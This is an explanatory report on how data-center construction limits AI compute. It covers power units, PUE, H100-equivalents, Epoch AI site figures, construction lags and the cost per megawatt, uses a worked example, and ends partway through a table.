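# Data-Center Construction as a Limit on AI Compute: Megawatts, Cost per Megawatt and Build Times

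## What an AI data center is and how its capacity is counted

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of the computing is done by accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Accelerators need a building with electricity, cooling and a network connection, so the rate at which companies finish data centers limits how many chips they can put to use each year. Estimating that limit requires care with units, because "one gigawatt" can describe a power plant, a building, the computers in the building or a plan for any of these.

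Many of the published figures come from the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps an open database of large sites. It counts buildings as one data center when they are near each other (usually within 10 km), share a hardware owner or operator, and run AI chips, so a campus of eight buildings is a single entry.

### The parts, in the order power reaches them

A data center gets its electricity from the public grid, an onsite power plant, or both. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus built for OpenAI, was to start on natural gas turbines and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a site that depends on them needs spares. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that reliable onsite gas power requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the load it serves. A data center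 that draws 1 GW (1,000 megawatts, or MW) would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, so using the power plant's capacity as the data center's would overstate the data center's size.

Grid power arrives at a substation, where large transformers lower the transmission voltage to a level the site can distribute. Switchgear, a bank of heavy switches and circuit breakers, then divides the power among the buildings and isolates a circuit when a fault occurs. Sites that start on their own turbines still need a substation because almost all of them eventually join the grid, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

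If the main power supply fails, batteries carry the load for the short time that diesel generators need to start. Plans for one of the Project Rainier data centers, which Amazon builds for Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators. Designers have often sized the generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so the air-quality permit for the generators is a rough guide to the data center's capacity. Epoch AI warns that this guide is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to cover their peak load.

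The power ends up in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the servers. Chips that constantly exchange data work faster when they sit close together, so Nvidia fits 72 GPUs into one rack of its GB200 NVL72 system. Such a rack draws about 120 kilowatts (kW), according to *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024) by the think tank Institute for Progress. A rack in an ordinary corporate data center draws 10 kW or less.

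Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building must remove as fast as it is produced. Conventional air cooling can handle racks of roughly 20 to 30 kW. AI data centers instead pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers, large refrigeration machines on the roof or beside the building. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils, while a water-cooled one transfers the heat to a second loop of water, part of which evaporates in a cooling tower. Epoch estimates the capacity of many sites by counting the chillers and fans visible in satellite images.

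### Why megawatts, and which megawatts

Each part of this chain has a power rating, and the part with the lowest rating sets the limit for the site. Adding floor space without adding transformers and chillers doesn't let the site run more chips. Floor area is also a poor measure of capacity because power density varies so much. By the figures above, one AI rack uses as much power as a dozen ordinary ones. Chip counts are unreliable too, because chip models differ in power draw and speed, and an owner can replace one generation with the next while the building and its grid connection stay the same. For these reasons, the industry usually states a data center's size in megawatts and its construction cost per megawatt.

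A data center's capacity in megawatts can mean either its IT power or its facility power. IT power (or critical IT power) is the capacity available to servers and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus everything else the site needs at its peak, mainly cooling and the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. The ratio of facility power to IT power at peak is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Operators usually publish an average PUE over a year, which is lower because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at hyperscalers (the companies with the largest fleets of data centers, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

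Epoch AI has also worked out the whole chain from chip to facility, using Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems and a peak PUE of 1.4. For GPUs that draw 100 MW between them, the multipliers give:

| What the figure includes | Multiplier | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | – | 100 MW |
| Servers: adds ordinary processors and the links inside the server | × 1.53 | 153 MW |
| IT power: adds switches between servers and management computers | × 1.14 | 174 MW |
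| Facility power: adds cooling, conversion losses and lighting | × 1.4 | 244 MW |

The GPUs account for only 41% of the facility power. With a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2, the last line would be 209 MW.

A company that announces "a one-gigawatt data center" may mean facility power or IT power. If it means facility power, the computers get between 714 MW (at a peak PUE of 1.4) and 833 MW (at 1.2). If it means IT power, they get the full 1,000 MW, which, after setting aside power for the switches, is enough for about 7,300 of the 120 kW racks, or some 526,000 GPUs. The data center can therefore run 20 to 40% more chips if the gigawatt refers to IT power.

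### Computing capacity in H100-equivalents

Megawatts measure what a building can supply. For what the chips can compute, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database defines it through peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

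A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its peak speed divided by the H100's. Nvidia's data sheet lists an H100 peak twice as high as the one used here, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications, which most workloads do not allow. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on specifications and does not account for memory and network speed, which affect how much of the peak a real workload reaches.

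Sites can rank differently by power and by computing capacity. On 30 November 2026, Epoch AI listed the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100 equivalents, and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100 equivalents. Abilene has a fifth less power but a quarter more computing capacity because its chips deliver more computing per watt.

The amount of compute per megawatt also rises over time. OpenAI has disclosed a computing fleet of about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and about 1.7 million H100e. Power grew roughly ninefold in two years, and computing capacity grew seventeenfold. A gigawatt that opens in 2026 therefore adds more compute than one that opened in 2023, so a limit on the megawatts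 built restricts compute less than it would if the ratio were fixed.

### Peak and average, stock and additions

All the megawatt figures so far are capacities, meaning the most power a site can draw at one moment. Average consumption is lower because chips sit idle between jobs and equipment is shut down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts it at 60 to 80% of capacity, so a site with 1,000 MW of facility power would draw 600 to 800 MW on average.

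Energy statistics report consumption in watt-hours, which must be converted to average power before it can be compared with capacity. According to the IEA, the world's data centers, most of them not devoted to AI, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 55 GW. The data centers' total capacity must be considerably larger.

Capacity can also be counted either as a stock, meaning everything in operation at a given date, or as the additions of a single year. OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW, and its net addition during that year was 1.3 GW. When a fleet grows this fast, the two numbers are close enough to confuse. Construction limits only the additions, because existing capacity keeps running even if the next building is late.

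### The stages of a megawatt

A megawatt of capacity passes through several stages before it powers any chips. The boundaries between stages are not always sharp, and a large campus usually has buildings in several stages at once.

- **Announced.** A company has stated a plan. It may have neither permits nor a power supply, and plans shrink: the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four.
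- **Permitted.** Local authorities have approved some part of the work, such as the buildings or the generators. Permits describe the intended site in detail, but do not oblige anyone to build it.
- **Under construction.** Crews have cleared land or started on buildings. Satellite images show this stage well.
- **Energized.** Power and cooling work, and the hall can run chips now.
- **Filled with chips.** Servers are in place and running. Operators fill their halls progressively, as the IEA points out, and often secure a larger grid connection than they need at first.

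A data center's planned capacity can be much larger than its current capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, gives New Carlisle 1,037 MW of current IT power and 1,925 MW at completion in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity, at a projected 2,263 MW, but was not among the five largest operating sites that month. Company announcements do not always say when each part of a campus will open, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) noted when the database began.

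Totals for different stages cannot be compared, and adding them can count the same capacity twice. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that more than 23 GW of IT capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. That figure covers data centers of every kind, while Epoch's total for late 2026 covers only energized capacity at AI sites. Some of the capacity BloombergNEF counted will have opened by then and will appear in both totals.

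A chip that a manufacturer has sold may still be in a warehouse or waiting for installation. The newsletter essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation. When Epoch AI estimates the H100e at an individual site, it usually does not know which chips the site holds, so it infers their number from the IT power. This in effect treats every energized hall as full.

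### The stock at the end of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Epoch AI's data covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1,246 MW of IT power.

These numbers change within days. On 27 November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, and New Carlisle was the largest. Most of the extra 0.6 GW came from sites already in the database. The entry for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW, and the one for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio rose by at least 200 MW.

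Over longer periods, the totals also grow because Epoch finds more sites, so subtracting an old total from a new one does not give the amount built in between. The database started in November 2025 with 13 data centers and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it had reached 86 sites and 44%, according to the update list on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the database's share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below about 100 MW make up an unknown part of the missing capacity.

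The better-documented estimate of world capacity starts from chips instead of buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in early 2026, reports that the accelerators Epoch tracks would draw over 10 GW by themselves. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of all chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 by 2.5 to account for servers, networks and cooling, and gets about 30 GW of facility power, close to the peak demand of New York State. This is what the chips would need if all of them ran at full power at once. If only four-fifths were installed, as the newsletter's estimate implies, the running chips would need about 24 GW. In July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) still described world AI power use as tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak.

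Epoch's coverage allows a rough estimate of the total power capacity of the world's AI data centers at the end of 2026. If the 20.4 GW of facility power it covers is 46% of the total, the total is about 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW because the share is uncertain. This calculation assumes that Epoch covers the same share of power as of computing capacity. But Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, whose chips do more work per watt than older ones, so the true total may well be above 44 GW.

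## How construction spending becomes a limit on compute

A company that wants to run more chips in two years has to start paying for the buildings now. Past construction spending therefore limits how much compute can run today. Calculating this limit takes four steps, which an invented example illustrates.

Suppose builders worldwide finish data centers with 10 GW of IT power this year and 15 GW next year. Each megawatt costs $14 million in facility capex, which covers land, buildings, electrical equipment and cooling but not servers. Epoch AI used this figure in November 2025 and has since lowered it to $12 million. Suppose also that all the new data centers hold Nvidia racks with 72 GPUs, and that each rack draws 120 kW.

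### From dollars to running chips

The megawatts that open in a given year depend on money that companies committed earlier:

IT megawatts finished in year t = facility spending committed in year t − L ÷ facility capex per megawatt

L is the lag in years between committing the money and switching on the hall. For the first sites in Epoch's database, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, so a lag of two years is reasonable for the example. With that lag, the $140 billion committed two years ago paid for the 10 GW that open this year, and the $210 billion committed last year paid for the 15 GW that open next year. Spending on new sites this year doesn't change the capacity that opens in either year.

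The next step converts megawatts into chips:

Accelerators that fit = IT megawatts ÷ power per accelerator

The power per GPU has to include its share of the server and the network. A 120 kW rack with 72 GPUs uses 1.67 kW per GPU, and the switches and management computers outside the rack add 14%, for a total of 1.9 kW. At that rate, the halls that open this year can power 5.26 million GPUs, and next year's can power 7.89 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a figure of about 132 kW for the same type of rack, which would reduce the number of GPUs that this year's 10 GW can power by 9%, to 4.8 million.

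Multiplying by speed gives compute:

Compute = accelerators × performance of each

One GPU in a GB200 rack has the peak speed of 2.53 H100s. This year's new halls can therefore hold 13.3 million H100e, and next year's can hold 20 million, about as much as all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025. Data-center-limited compute, the most that could run at a given date if chips were plentiful, is the sum of these additions and the compute in the halls that were already open.

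The last step brings in chip supply, because a finished hall without chips computes nothing. Both chips and halls can wait for each other from one year to the next:

Accelerators installed = the smaller of (new chips + chips in storage) and (places in new halls + empty places in older halls)

Suppose manufacturers deliver 6 million GPUs this year and 7 million next year. Data centers add only 5.26 million places this year, so buildings are the limit and 740,000 GPUs go into storage. Next year they add 7.89 million places, enough for the stored GPUs and the 7 million new ones, with about 160,000 places, or 300 MW, left empty. Chips are then the limit, even though chip production was not cut and construction did not run ahead of plan. Over the two years, data centers add 13.16 million places and manufacturers deliver 13 million GPUs, so a forecast based only on the totals would miss the first-year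 shortage of places.

Some chips are always idle, even when there are enough data halls to hold them. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between a chip's sale and its first use. At 6 million GPUs a year, that delay would keep about 1.5 million out of service at any moment. Epoch's model of OpenAI's fleet allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, which would idle 0.75 to 3 million GPUs in this example. Idle chips are therefore evidence of a building shortage only if there are more of them than the normal delay would produce.

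### Why spending runs ahead of capacity

In a growing industry, the facilities that companies order this year are larger than the ones that open this year. If the capacity finished each year grows by a factor g, then the capacity that opens L years from now is g^L times today's. At a constant cost per megawatt,

facility spending committed this year = g^L × cost of the facilities finished this year

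In the example, capacity grows from 10 to 15 GW, so g is 1.5. With a lag of one year, companies would commit $210 billion this year while opening facilities that cost $140 billion. With a lag of two years and continued growth of 50%, they would order 22.5 GW for $315 billion, 2.25 times the cost of what opens. A lag of three years would raise the ratio to almost 3.4.

The formula counts the whole cost on the day of the commitment, but companies usually pay contractors as the work proceeds. If they spread the payments evenly over the lag, the ratio falls to (g^L − 1) ÷ (L × ln g). For a two-year lag, the ratio is 1.54, so the companies would pay $216 billion this year. Reported capital expenditure is closer to this number than to the $315 billion, because it reflects payments and completed work more than signed orders.

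Dividing this year's construction spending by the cost per megawatt overstates how much capacity opens this year, because some of the money is for later projects. Forecasts put the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at about $600 billion. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that this would pay for close to 50 GW. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, expected roughly 20 GW of new capacity in the United States that year. He said that a good part of the money was for later years, and that Google's budget, for instance, included construction for 2027 and deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

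Most of the gap, however, arises because the 50 GW figure comes from dividing spending on new equipment by the price of renting a gigawatt for one year, about $13 billion. Buying a gigawatt costs far more, about $38 billion including servers by Epoch's estimate, so $600 billion would pay for about 16 GW. Patel did not break down the spending by year, so the size of the early payments is unknown.

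The lag also differs between parts of a data center. Companies can order servers much later than substations or turbines, so the factor g^L is larger for the facility than for the chips. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel put the world's additions at 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. On these figures, with a two-year lag and a constant cost per megawatt, the halls that companies were committing to in 2026 would cost 2.3 times as much as those that opened that year.

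### Which input matters most

The table shows how this year's additions in the example, 5.26 million GPUs at baseline, change when one input (cost, lag or power per chip) is 25% higher or lower. Past spending, which grew by 50% a year, is the same in every case.

| Input | 25% higher | 25% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Facility capex per MW ($14 million) | 4.21 million GPUs (−20%) | 7.02 million (+33%) |
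| Power per GPU (1.9 kW) | 4.21 million GPUs (−20%) | 7.02 million (+33%) |
| Lag (2 years) | 4.30 million GPUs (−18%) | 6.45 million (+22%) |

Cost and power per GPU have the same effect because the formula divides by both. The effect of the lag depends on how fast spending grows. If the lag is half a year longer, the halls opening today come from an older budget, smaller by a factor of 1.5^0.5, or 1.22. If spending doubled every year, the same half-year would reduce additions by 29%, more than a 25% increase in cost or power would. In general, a 25% increase in the lag reduces additions more than a 25% increase in cost or power when g^L exceeds 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. The example is just below that point, at 2.25, so delay would matter most for an industry that grows slightly faster or builds slightly more slowly.

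These numbers are for a lag that has always been longer, but the loss is much larger in the year the lag lengthens. If all projects started after a certain date take two and a half years instead of two, no new hall opens for six months, and the year that should have added 10 GW adds only 4.5 GW. The following year adds 12.2 GW instead of 15 GW, which is the 18% loss shown in the table.

The three inputs also act at different times. A change in power per chip affects every hall that is still empty, even one that has just opened. A rise in construction prices mostly affects projects without a signed contract, so it reduces the capacity that opens two years later. None of the three changes total operating capacity much within a year. When capacity grows 50% a year, each year's additions make up a third of the total, so a 20% shortfall in those additions leaves the total only about 7% smaller.

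The inputs are not equally likely to change by 25%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 large AI systems from 2019 to 2025. Among the leading systems, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and power by a factor of 2.0, so power per chip rose by about 25% a year. At that rate, a hall with fixed power would hold a fifth fewer chips after a year, but performance per chip also grew by a factor of 1.6, so the hall's compute would still rise by 28%. Chip counts are therefore misleading here, and compute per megawatt is the useful measure.

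### More compute from the same megawatts

Compute per megawatt follows from two numbers, a chip's speed and its share of IT power. Epoch AI gives both for several chips that were common in 2025:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |

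Google's TPUs since the fifth generation average about 1,009 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt. A megawatt of GB200 servers has 1.76 times the peak speed of a megawatt of H100 servers, with no change to the building's power supply.

Real sites differ in how much compute they have per megawatt. On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e (1,175 H100e per MW), and New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e (789 per MW). Colossus 2 had 36% more compute with 9% less power. New Carlisle runs mainly on Trainium2 chips, which explains most of the difference. At Colossus 2's ratio, New Carlisle would have had about 1.2 million H100e.

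These ratios are only as accurate as the chip data behind them. SpaceXAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch has to assume the chip type at most other sites. The ratio for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, for example, is assumed rather than measured, and at 1,209 H100e per MW it almost exactly matches the GB200 value in the table.

The gain in useful work may be larger than the gain in H100e. In the later interview, Patel said the newest chips of 2026 (Nvidia's GB300, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3) have three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. He did not define performance, and H100e does not account for memory and network speed or the use of even shorter number formats.

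An owner can also raise compute by replacing old chips in an existing hall. A one-gigawatt hall holds 688,000 H100s. If the owner replaces them all with GB200 servers, the hall holds 478,000 GPUs and its compute rises from 688,000 to 1.21 million H100e. Adding the same 522,000 H100e in a new building would take 431 MW and cost $6 billion at $14 million per megawatt.

Replacing old chips uses up new ones quickly, however. Each new GPU needs the power of 1.44 old ones, so it adds 2.53 H100e and removes 1.44, for a net gain of 1.09. In a new hall, it would add the full 2.53. Replacing working chips therefore makes sense when megawatts are scarcer than chips, but it wastes more than half of each new chip's contribution when chips are scarcer. The old chips could move to a cheaper building with spare power, but they would need megawatts there too.

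Old halls don't always suit new racks either. Many have only air cooling, so installing a 120 kW rack requires new pipes, pumps and wiring, and part of the hall is out of service during the work. The problem grows with each generation of racks, and Patel expects Nvidia's coming Kyber racks to draw almost a megawatt each.

So far, owners have mostly kept their old chips. According to *Nvidia, AMD, Amkor, Arista @ UBS Tech Conference*, a newsletter's notes on an investor event, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress confirmed that there had been no replacement cycle yet for data-center GPUs and that almost all shipments added to the installed base. Patel reported that some AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at $2.40 an hour, against a cost of about $1.40, when the chip was already several years old. An owner who can rent out an old chip at that price has little reason to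 scrap it, unless they need its space for a new one. The industry has therefore hardly used replacement to add compute, and existing buildings could support more compute than they hold.

### The records for a single site

Epoch AI has measured the growth of the largest data center in two ways. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth factor of 3.3 a year. In September, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. The sites that held the records were:

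| Date | IT power record | Compute record |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, 237 MW | Google Papillion, 80,000 H100e |
| September 2024 | – | Colossus 1, 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, 278 MW | Colossus 1, 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, 398 MW | New Carlisle, 300,000 |
| October 2025 | – | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, 626 MW | New Carlisle, 470,000 |
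| February 2026 | – | Meta Prometheus, 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, 910 MW | New Carlisle, 690,000 |
| May 2026 | – | Meta Prometheus, 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, 946 MW | – |

A dash means the record did not change that month. In its June analysis, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to take the compute record as well, at the start of July.

If compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, compute per watt grows by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.43, a year. Doubling times of 7 months for compute and 10 months for power give the same result, since 2^(12/7 − 12/10) is also about 1.43.

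The 43% a year figure is rough because the two analyses end at different dates and often follow different sites. For example, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus held the compute record but never the power record. New Carlisle stayed at about 755 H100e per MW through all three of its records because Amazon kept installing the same chip. The ratio improves in jumps, when a site with newer chips takes the lead.

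The growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch repeated both fits many times with small random changes to the dates and sizes, and most results gave annual growth factors between 2.3 and 5.1 for compute and between 1.5 and 2.9 for power. An error in a site's estimated power usually carries over into its estimated compute, so it is unlikely that compute growth is at the low end while power growth is at the high end, which would mean no gain in compute per watt.

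Other evidence suggests a slightly slower gain. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per MW in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had 1,175 in the summer of 2026, an increase of 31% a year within one company. The growth of OpenAI's fleet from 2023 to 2025 implies a gain of about a third a year. Pilz and colleagues measured 34% a year for the leading systems from 2019 to 2025, using 16-bit speed. Dividing their growth rate for performance (2.5x a year) by their growth rate for power (2.0x) would give only 25%, so this method is imprecise.

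If compute per watt improves by 35% a year, the 15 GW that open next year can hold 27 million H100e instead of 20 million. Megawatts grow by half from one year to the next, but the compute they can hold doubles.

The same effect could keep the compute record on trend while the power record falls behind. Epoch AI projects that three sites would set power records in 2028, each with about half the capacity that the trend predicts. For compute, Epoch expected no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, for example, is projected to have 1,676 MW and 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. That is about 2,200 H100e per MW, almost twice the ratio of Colossus 2, and it depends on chips that are not yet in wide use. Epoch considers the five projected power records weak evidence of a slowdown because the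 construction dates may still change.

The formula uses the world total, which none of these records measures. Builders could add many gigawatts at medium-sized sites without setting a record, or set records with a few giant campuses while total capacity grows more slowly.

### When more money does not build more

The first step of the calculation treats the cost of a megawatt as fixed, so that 50% more spending buys 50% more capacity. This works as long as suppliers can expand. When transformers, turbines, electricians or grid connections are scarce, buyers bid against each other, and part of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more capacity.

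How large that part is depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of megawatts rises when their price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of e, multiplying spending by s multiplies the megawatts built by s^(e ÷ (1 + e)). In the example, spending rises from $140 billion to $210 billion, with these results:

| Elasticity of supply | Capacity built | Price per MW |
|---|---|---|
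| Unlimited (the simple formula) | 15 GW | $14 million |
| 1 | 12.2 GW | $17.1 million |
| 0 (fixed supply) | 10 GW | $21 million |

The property firm Cushman & Wakefield found that the cost per megawatt in the United States and Canada rose 21% between late 2024 and its 2026 guide, while general inflation was about 5%, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Iacobacci, in *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets*, finds that construction costs in the main data-center regions are rising about twice as fast as the national average. The consultancy Turner & Townsend found a smaller average rise of 5.5% in 2025 across 52 markets worldwide, but its figure covers traditional data centers, not the liquid-cooled halls that AI needs.

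Some of the 21% increase reflects a change in the buildings rather than scarcity, because newer halls contain more cooling and electrical equipment per square meter. Construction volumes also grew quickly over the same period, which could not have happened if supply were nearly fixed. The American figures are consistent with a supply elasticity well above zero, but they are too coarse to estimate its value.

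Buyers accept higher prices because waiting is expensive. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates the cost of delay by multiplying the hours that GPUs stand idle during construction by the number of GPUs and the market rent for one, which is $2.40 an hour for an H100. It then adds the result to the cost of the slower option. The method gives about $1.2 billion for each month of delay for a gigawatt with 688,000 H100s. Finishing six months earlier would be worth about $7 billion, half the cost of the facility in the example.

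This is a high estimate of what a buyer should pay. It counts rent without subtracting electricity and other running costs, and it assumes that every GPU would have been rented every hour. A company that has not yet bought its chips, or can put them in another building, also loses less from a delay. But even a third of the amount would justify a large premium for a turbine or transformer that arrives early, and prices rise when every buyer reasons this way.

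Money spent on turbines does not always add capacity. Patel described buyers who had seen the power shortage coming between 2023 and 2025, reserved turbines from the three large manufacturers, and could later resell them at a premium. A data center that buys one of these turbines opens sooner, but another has to wait longer, because the supply of turbines grows only when the manufacturers expand their factories.

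Grid connections cause a different failure, because they take longer than the building. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) gives one to two years for commissioning a large data center and four to eight years for permitting and building a transmission line. Boston Consulting Group, as quoted by the University of Florida, gives two to three years for a data center on a new site and four to eight for the grid studies and upgrades it needs. The formula doesn't show this difference because it uses a single lag, L. The capacity that opens in a given year is limited by whichever of the buildings, equipment and power supply can support the least, and each of these depends on decisions made in a different year.

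If the halls for 10 GW in the example are ready but the grid can supply only 8 GW, the formula overstates this year's capacity by a quarter, and $28 billion of buildings have no power. Spending more this year cannot supply the missing 2 GW, because the application for the grid connection needed to go in years earlier.

Builders who can't get enough power from the grid can still pay for alternatives. In the same interview, Patel argued that when the most efficient turbines are sold out, they can use smaller turbines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries. Onsite power might then cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500. That adds $2 million per megawatt, but spread over five years it is only about 7 cents per hour for an H100 that rents for $2 or more. *Moving bits instead of watts* proposes building in regions that already have spare power and sending the data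 there, and calculates that construction would cost 44 to 47% less than expanding the energy system where demand is. Both options make the supply of megawatts more elastic and the simple formula more accurate, provided that builders choose them early enough to get the equipment and permits in time.

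## What a megawatt of data-center capacity costs

In Epoch AI's current cost model, a megawatt of IT power at a typical American site costs about $38 million, of which $12 million is for the facility and $26 million is for servers and network equipment. Other published figures range from about $10 million to $50 million per megawatt, mostly because they count different things. Some leave out the servers, some measure capacity by something other than IT power, and a few include a power plant.

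### What the money buys

Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* divides the construction cost of American data centers into four parts. The table applies the average shares to Columbus, Ohio, where an air-cooled data center costs $9.8 million per megawatt. Liquid-cooled data centers of similar capacity cost 7 to 10% more on average, so the last column is based on an assumed cost of $10.63 million per megawatt.

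| Part | Share, air-cooled | Share, liquid-cooled | Per MW, air-cooled | Per MW, liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical plant | 54% | 48% | $5.29 million | $5.10 million |
| Mechanical plant, mainly cooling | 22% | 33% | $2.16 million | $3.51 million |
| Shell and interior | 14% | 9% | $1.37 million | $0.96 million |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 10% | $0.98 million | $1.06 million |

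Electrical plant accounts for about half the cost in both designs. Liquid cooling adds $1.35 million of mechanical plant per megawatt, but denser racks need less floor space, so the shell costs $0.41 million less. Labor isn't listed separately because the cost of each part includes the wages of the crews that build it, so the breakdown can't show how much of a price rise comes from wages.

Turner & Townsend's index excludes land, utility works, site works, professional fees and all active IT equipment, which an owner also has to pay for. Epoch AI's $12 million figure includes land, substations and fiber connections, which at Columbus prices would account for $1.2 million to $1.5 million of it.

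A site with its own power plant costs more. By the IEA's rule, each megawatt of load needs 1.3 to 1.7 MW of gas generators. If facility power is 1.3 times IT power, each megawatt of IT power needs 1.7 to 2.2 MW of generators. At Patel's $1,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt, the plant would add $2.5 million to $7.7 million per megawatt of IT power. The top of this range combines the most expensive equipment with the most spare generators. It is probably too high, because a site with many small generators loses little capacity when one fails and so needs fewer spares.

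The servers and network cost about twice as much as the facility. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total yearly cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center. That share implies a cost of roughly $21 million per megawatt for the servers and $5 million for the network.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt: $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. In the same announcement, it put the cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power and said that facility power is typically 1.3 times IT power. These numbers seem to conflict, because $44 billion is almost 1.5 times $30 billion, not 1.3 times.

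The $44 billion, however, is the cost per gigawatt of server power, and IT power is 1.14 times server power. With both ratios, the figures agree:

$44 billion per GW of server power ÷ 1.14 = $38.6 billion per GW of IT power

$38.6 billion per GW of IT power ÷ 1.3 = $29.7 billion per GW of facility power

Epoch AI now estimates costs of $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for construction per gigawatt of IT power. Dividing the two November amounts by 1.14 gives $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion, so the estimate has hardly changed. The fall in facility cost from $14 million to $12 million per megawatt is almost entirely due to a change of unit. The earlier worked example used $14 million per megawatt of IT power. At Epoch's price, its $140 billion budget would build about 11.4 GW instead of 10 GW.

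Epoch estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by these rates. For New Carlisle, which has 1,037 MW, the estimate is about $39 billion. Epoch uses the same rates for every type of chip and every opening date because the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. Two sites of equal power therefore get the same estimate, even if one owner negotiated a large discount or built in an expensive city.

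Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier published the detailed version of the estimate in May 2026. It models a data center with 1 GW of IT power that is owned by an American hyperscaler, runs on grid power and contains Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks. Epoch AI takes the server and network costs from SemiAnalysis's public estimates. It calculates the facility cost by averaging Turner & Townsend's costs for the main American markets and adding the 7 to 10% premium for liquid cooling. It estimates the cost of land from the acreage of 18 large data centers and an average price per acre. Because Epoch's facility cost is based on Turner & Townsend's index, the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

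### Why published figures differ

The same data center can have very different prices per megawatt. The table uses Epoch's costs, with facility power at 1.3 times IT power.

| What the price covers | Divided by | Price per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Facility power | $9 million |
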